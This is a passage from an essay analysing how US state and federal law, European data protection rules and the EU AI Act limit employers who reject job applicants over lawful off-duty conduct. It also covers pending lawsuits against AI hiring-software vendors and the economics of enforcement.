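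An applicant in North Dakota has 300 days to sue or file a complaint. The remedy can include an injunction and up to two years' back pay, minus what the applicant earned, or could have earned with reasonable effort, in the meantime. Someone who takes ten weeks to find another $60,000 job loses about $11,500, which adds only $58 to the cost of rejecting them if q is 0.5 percent. Someone who stays out of work for two years loses $120,000, which adds $600. Laws based on lost pay therefore add the most to the cost of rejecting people whom few other employers will hire, who are also the people competition protects least. But the employer pays more only if the applicant finds out and sues.

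Colorado's statute makes it unlawful to "terminate the employment of any employee" over lawful off-duty activity, according to Justia's *Unlawful Prohibition of Legal Activities as a Condition of Employment* (2021), but does not mention refusing to hire. The omission looks deliberate because the state's general discrimination law does cover refusing to hire, as the Aurora Municipal Code's *Discriminatory or Unfair Employment Practices* (2022) shows.

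A law that covers only dismissal could encourage employers to screen applicants. A Colorado owner can reject an applicant for political campaigning without legal risk, but dismissing the same person for it after hiring could mean paying lost wages and the worker's legal fees. An owner who might otherwise have waited to see whether a new worker's politics became a nuisance now has a reason to spend $4 on screening before hiring.

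Courts in Colorado have also read the exceptions broadly. A federal court found that employees owe a duty of loyalty in their public communications, and another found a conflict of interest where private activities could damage the employer's reputation with important outsiders. These rulings give employers a defense when customers' threats to leave make dismissal profitable, so the law protects workers least where competition most encourages discrimination. The courts also held that state-licensed medical cannabis use was not "lawful", because federal law prohibited it. Workers who win can recover only lost wages and benefits, and those at businesses with 15 or fewer employees cannot recover their legal fees.

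### Partial protection, and almost none

California's Labor Code bars employers from adopting policies that stop employees from taking part in politics or that control their political affiliations. Although the law refers to employees, the state's supreme court applied it in 1979 to a telephone company accused of refusing to hire openly gay people, reasoning that the open struggle for gay rights was political activity. The law covers rules and policies, so an applicant whom one manager rejects over one online post may have trouble showing that a policy existed.

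Since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalizing applicants for using cannabis away from work. The building trades and jobs that need federal clearance are exempt, and employers may still test for signs of current impairment. Around 30 states protect people who use tobacco. Indiana's law, for example, covers job applicants and lets them sue for damages, but exempts religious organizations. Laws like these can stop an employer from rejecting an applicant for smoking, but not for going to a protest.

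Elsewhere, the default is at-will employment, the American rule that either side may end a job of indefinite length without cause or notice. ALFA International's *Labor & Employment* cites Colorado decisions that state it. An applicant has even less protection than an at-will employee, having no job to lose. Texas and Georgia have no general statute on lawful private conduct, though Texas does bar employers from refusing to hire people because they belong, or don't belong, to a union. Otherwise, qL is usually zero for a warehouse owner in either state who rejects an applicant for drinking at weekends or supporting a party.

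| Law | Does it cover applicants? | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, listed off-duty activities | Yes | Business conflicts, drug and alcohol policies, federal requirements | Damages; state penalty of $300 to $500 |
| North Dakota, any lawful activity | Yes | Direct business conflict, genuine job requirement | Injunction; up to two years' back pay |
| Colorado, any lawful activity | No, only dismissal | Job-related limits, conflict of interest or its appearance | Lost wages and benefits |
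| California, political activity | Text refers to employees, but the courts have applied it to hiring | Covers rules and policies, so single decisions are harder to challenge | Damages |
| California, cannabis | Yes | Building trades, federal clearance, current impairment | Damages |
| Indiana, tobacco | Yes | Religious organizations | Damages |
| Texas and Georgia, private conduct in general | No | No general protection | None |

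### What federal law adds

Federal law protects two kinds of private conduct nationwide, one of which is religious practice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with at least 15 workers from rejecting people over religion, race, color, sex or national origin. For a warehouse with 100 workers, it caps damages other than lost pay at $50,000. If an applicant could count on that sum, a q of 2.5 percent would be enough to deter the owner with a d of $2,000.

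The National Labor Relations Act bars most private employers from refusing to hire union supporters. An employer that breaks this rule usually owes back pay, again minus the applicant's other earnings, and sometimes must offer the job. In the earlier example, rejecting a union supporter saved the warehouse an expected $2,000 a year and cost $500. If the rejected supporter finds equivalent work in ten weeks, the employer still gains on average unless the chance of having to pay back pay is above 13 percent. Federal law does not stop a private employer from rejecting someone for party politics or drinking.

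Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report from a consumer reporting agency must tell the applicant in writing and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights, then send another notice afterward. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* notes that employers must also certify to the agency that they are following the rules. The applicant can dispute errors, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate.

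These rules should help an applicant if the software matched them with a stranger's account and the employer waits for the correction. They do much less for an applicant who actually wrote the posts. The employer can still reject that person for any legal reason, and can turn away anyone who refuses permission. But in New York or North Dakota, a copy of the report could give the applicant the evidence they need to sue.

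The act does not cover an employer's own search, so a manager who types an applicant's name into a search engine does not need permission or have to send a notice. When a thorough search took hours of staff time, employers had a reason to buy reports and accept the paperwork that came with them. If an AI agent can do the search in-house for a few dollars, an employer may avoid both the vendor's fee and the duty to tell the applicant. Cheap detection can therefore reduce q as well as c.

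### Europe regulates the search

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies even when a manager looks up an applicant without buying a report. The employer needs a lawful reason to process the information and generally has to tell the applicant about it. In 2017, European regulators advised employers not to assume they may use a profile just because it is public. They said employers should look only at what is necessary and relevant to the job and should warn applicants beforehand, for instance in the job advertisement.

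The regulation gives extra protection to data on political opinions, religion, union membership and sex life. Employers usually can't process such data unless the applicant explicitly consents or another specific exception applies. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public", which may include a political post that anyone can see, though the employer still needs a lawful reason to use it. Data on drinking does not normally get this extra protection, but an employer would struggle to show that an applicant's weekend drinking is relevant to a job loading trucks.

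Applicants can also demand a copy of the data an employer holds on them. An American who suspects a secret search would normally have to sue to get that data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a regulator is unlikely to impose nearly that much over one manager's search. The right of access may matter more than the maximum fine because it makes applicants more likely to find out about a search.

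Britain kept most of these rules after leaving the EU. In a long-standing employment code, which it has been replacing with newer guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office told employers to vet people only where there was a significant risk and no less intrusive option, and to save comprehensive vetting for the successful applicant. Vetting this late raises the exclusion cost, because the employer has already paid for the interviews. In the earlier example, a rejection after the interviews wasted $500, compared with $20 for a check at the start. The office also audited AI recruitment tools in 2024 and found that some let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics, and some collected far more data than they needed. After the construction blacklist, Britain made it unlawful to compile or use lists of union members to discriminate against them, with minimum compensation of £5,000.

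The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its makers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it. Applicants will also be able to ask for an explanation of the software's role in a decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

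Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from using biometric data, such as photographs of faces, to infer someone's politics, religion or union membership. It also bans them from scoring people on their social behavior if the score leads to unjustified harm or to harm in an unrelated setting. A hiring score based on private posts might break that rule, but an employer could argue that it was assessing the applicant's suitability for work. An employer who reads a post and rejects its author without using a score would not break the rule.

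### The American cases

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, will help decide whether a company that sells screening software can be liable for discriminatory rejections by its customers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's tools disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims Workday challenged. The ruling lets California law apply to jobs in other states if the alleged discrimination came from Workday's operations in California, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026).

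None of this protects applicants from being rejected for their politics or drinking. But a vendor that faces claims from applicants to hundreds of employers has much more to lose than a single warehouse, and so more reason to check what its software does. That incentive depends heavily on whether the applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

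Workday argues that its customers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these points. If Workday is right, the features may have made little difference to these applicants. But it is hard for rejected applicants to prove anything either way, because they can't see whether software scored them.

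*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* could matter more for private conduct, because the plaintiffs don't have to prove discrimination. They filed it in California state court in January 2026, and it later moved to federal court. The complaint alleges that Eightfold compiled personal data on applicants without the disclosures and consent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the software labeled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their applications.

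Eightfold denies the allegations. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). If the courts accept that argument, vendors may be able to avoid the act by supplying a tool instead of a report, and applicants would lose their right to a notice and a copy. In October, Mills described the question as still undecided.

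Federal guidance from 2024 supported the plaintiffs' view. It said a company could fall under the act if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The consumer finance regulator has since withdrawn the guidance, but Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) points out that the statute has not changed.

The act allows $100 to $1,000 in damages for each willful violation. That is less than a year's pay, but a class action can cover every applicant, including those who never suspected anything. A vendor selling $29 reports would lose money on each one if it had to pay even the minimum. Federal courts, however, require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that California's appeals courts disagree about whether the same applies in state court.

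### Policy at the end of 2026

The federal government is retreating from disparate impact, the doctrine that an employer can be liable for a rule that excludes more of a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. The doctrine can indirectly protect some private conduct. For example, an employer that rejects everyone who posts against abortion may exclude far more members of some religions than others. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that the federal employment regulator's guidelines on the doctrine conflict with Title VII. In September, the attorneys general of 14 states replied that the doctrine remains valid and that they will enforce it under their own laws.

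In Title VII cases, private plaintiffs can still use the doctrine, so the retreat lowers q but not to zero. The retreat matters most for applicants who can't afford a lawyer or don't know what happened, since they depend on a regulator to investigate.

California passed the best-known new law on AI at work, but it doesn't cover hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in October 2025. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that the law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A person must corroborate any such decision that relies mainly on an automated system. Employers must also give workers a notice describing the data used, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings*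 (2026). The bill that the legislature passed was due to take effect in July 2027, with penalties of $500 per violation.

Like Colorado's off-duty statute, SB 947 makes it harder to dismiss employees but gives applicants no new protection. A human reviewer who shares the owner's distaste for someone's private conduct could also legally confirm the software's recommendation, unless another statute protects that conduct.

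Connecticut's SB 5 does apply to hiring. Since October 2026, it has barred employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by blaming AI, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills 2026). New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but the audits cover race and sex, so a tool that rejected every political campaigner could pass. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. The city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines.

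### Does the law change whom employers hire?

Economists do not seem to have studied whether off-duty conduct statutes change hiring, so it is unclear how many employers these laws deter. New York would be a good place to start because it added cannabis to its law in 2021. Researchers could send matched applications, with and without signs of legal cannabis use, to employers there and in a neighboring state with weaker protection.

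Lawsuits seem rare, judging by the published court decisions. Justia's notes on the Colorado statute list 11 cases in about three decades. Settlements and unreported cases would add to that number, and fear of a lawsuit may have stopped some dismissals. Even so, 11 is a small number for a law that covers most workers in a state, and the workers who were dismissed at least knew who had dismissed them.

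Evidence on other laws is mixed. The racial gap in how often employers contacted applicants was smaller at federal contractors, which face closer scrutiny, but those companies may differ in other ways. The bans on checking credit and criminal records changed hiring, partly because employers guessed at what they could no longer check. In the ten Republican states, the Muslim applicant received one interview invitation from 44 applications, even though Title VII applied in all of them. That sample is very small, but it suggests a ban may do little if employers can look applicants up in private. German employers also called union members less often, although European law treats union membership as sensitive data. In that experiment, though, applicants disclosed their membership on their résumés.

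### Markets or statutes

The argument for leaving this to markets is strongest where few employers care about applicants' private conduct, because rejected workers can find other jobs at the usual wage. A statute would then help little, but every employer would have to keep records and worry about lawsuits from people it rejected for other reasons. Some employers might avoid hiring anyone who seemed likely to sue.

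Freedom of association is a separate argument that doesn't depend on competition working well. A small business owner may want to work among people who share a faith or a cause, and most of us would not want the government choosing our companions. In Goldberg's model, the owner gives up money to satisfy this preference and values the companionship more. Employees have a similar freedom to refuse to work for a boss whose politics they hate. The argument is much weaker for a corporation with 10,000 staff, whose owners will never meet the person it rejected.

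Deciding which conduct is private is also difficult. A racist post may be lawful off-duty speech and also give an employer reason to fear that the applicant will harass colleagues. Broad statutes leave judges to draw that line through exceptions, and Colorado's cases show how much protection those exceptions can remove.

Supporters of statutes can reply that the harm depends on how many employers screen, which no single employer takes into account. One warehouse that rejects campaigners does little damage, but if nearly all warehouses do, people stop campaigning. Competing employers then have no rejected campaigners to hire, so competition doesn't undo the harm. Other citizens also lose out because they hear fewer opinions. Freedom of association is also a weaker defense when an employer rejects people only because of a score from a vendor that many employers share.

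A statute can even help employers that would prefer to be tolerant. Suppose customers threaten to boycott a restaurant unless it rejects an applicant known for unpopular opinions. If the law forbids all restaurants from rejecting applicants for their opinions, the owner can point to the law, and the customers can't switch to a competitor that would reject the applicant. Competition can't easily provide that protection, because each restaurant gains by giving in.

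The law may not need to deter many employers to protect wages. In the earlier example, employers with 950 of the town's 1,000 jobs screened applicants for the trait. A statute could close the wage gap by persuading employers with 50 of those 950 jobs to stop. But workers with the trait would still have to find the employers that don't screen, and if the search is hard enough, many would rather hide or give up the trait.

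A weakly enforced statute could do some good for small groups, but it would do more if applicants learned why employers rejected them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to disclose reports they purchase, and a similar rule for searches they run themselves would be less intrusive than a ban. An owner could still refuse to hire a campaigner where that is legal, but would have to tell the applicant what the search found. The applicant could then correct a mistake, sue where the law allows it, or show a rival warehouse that the only objection was a political post.
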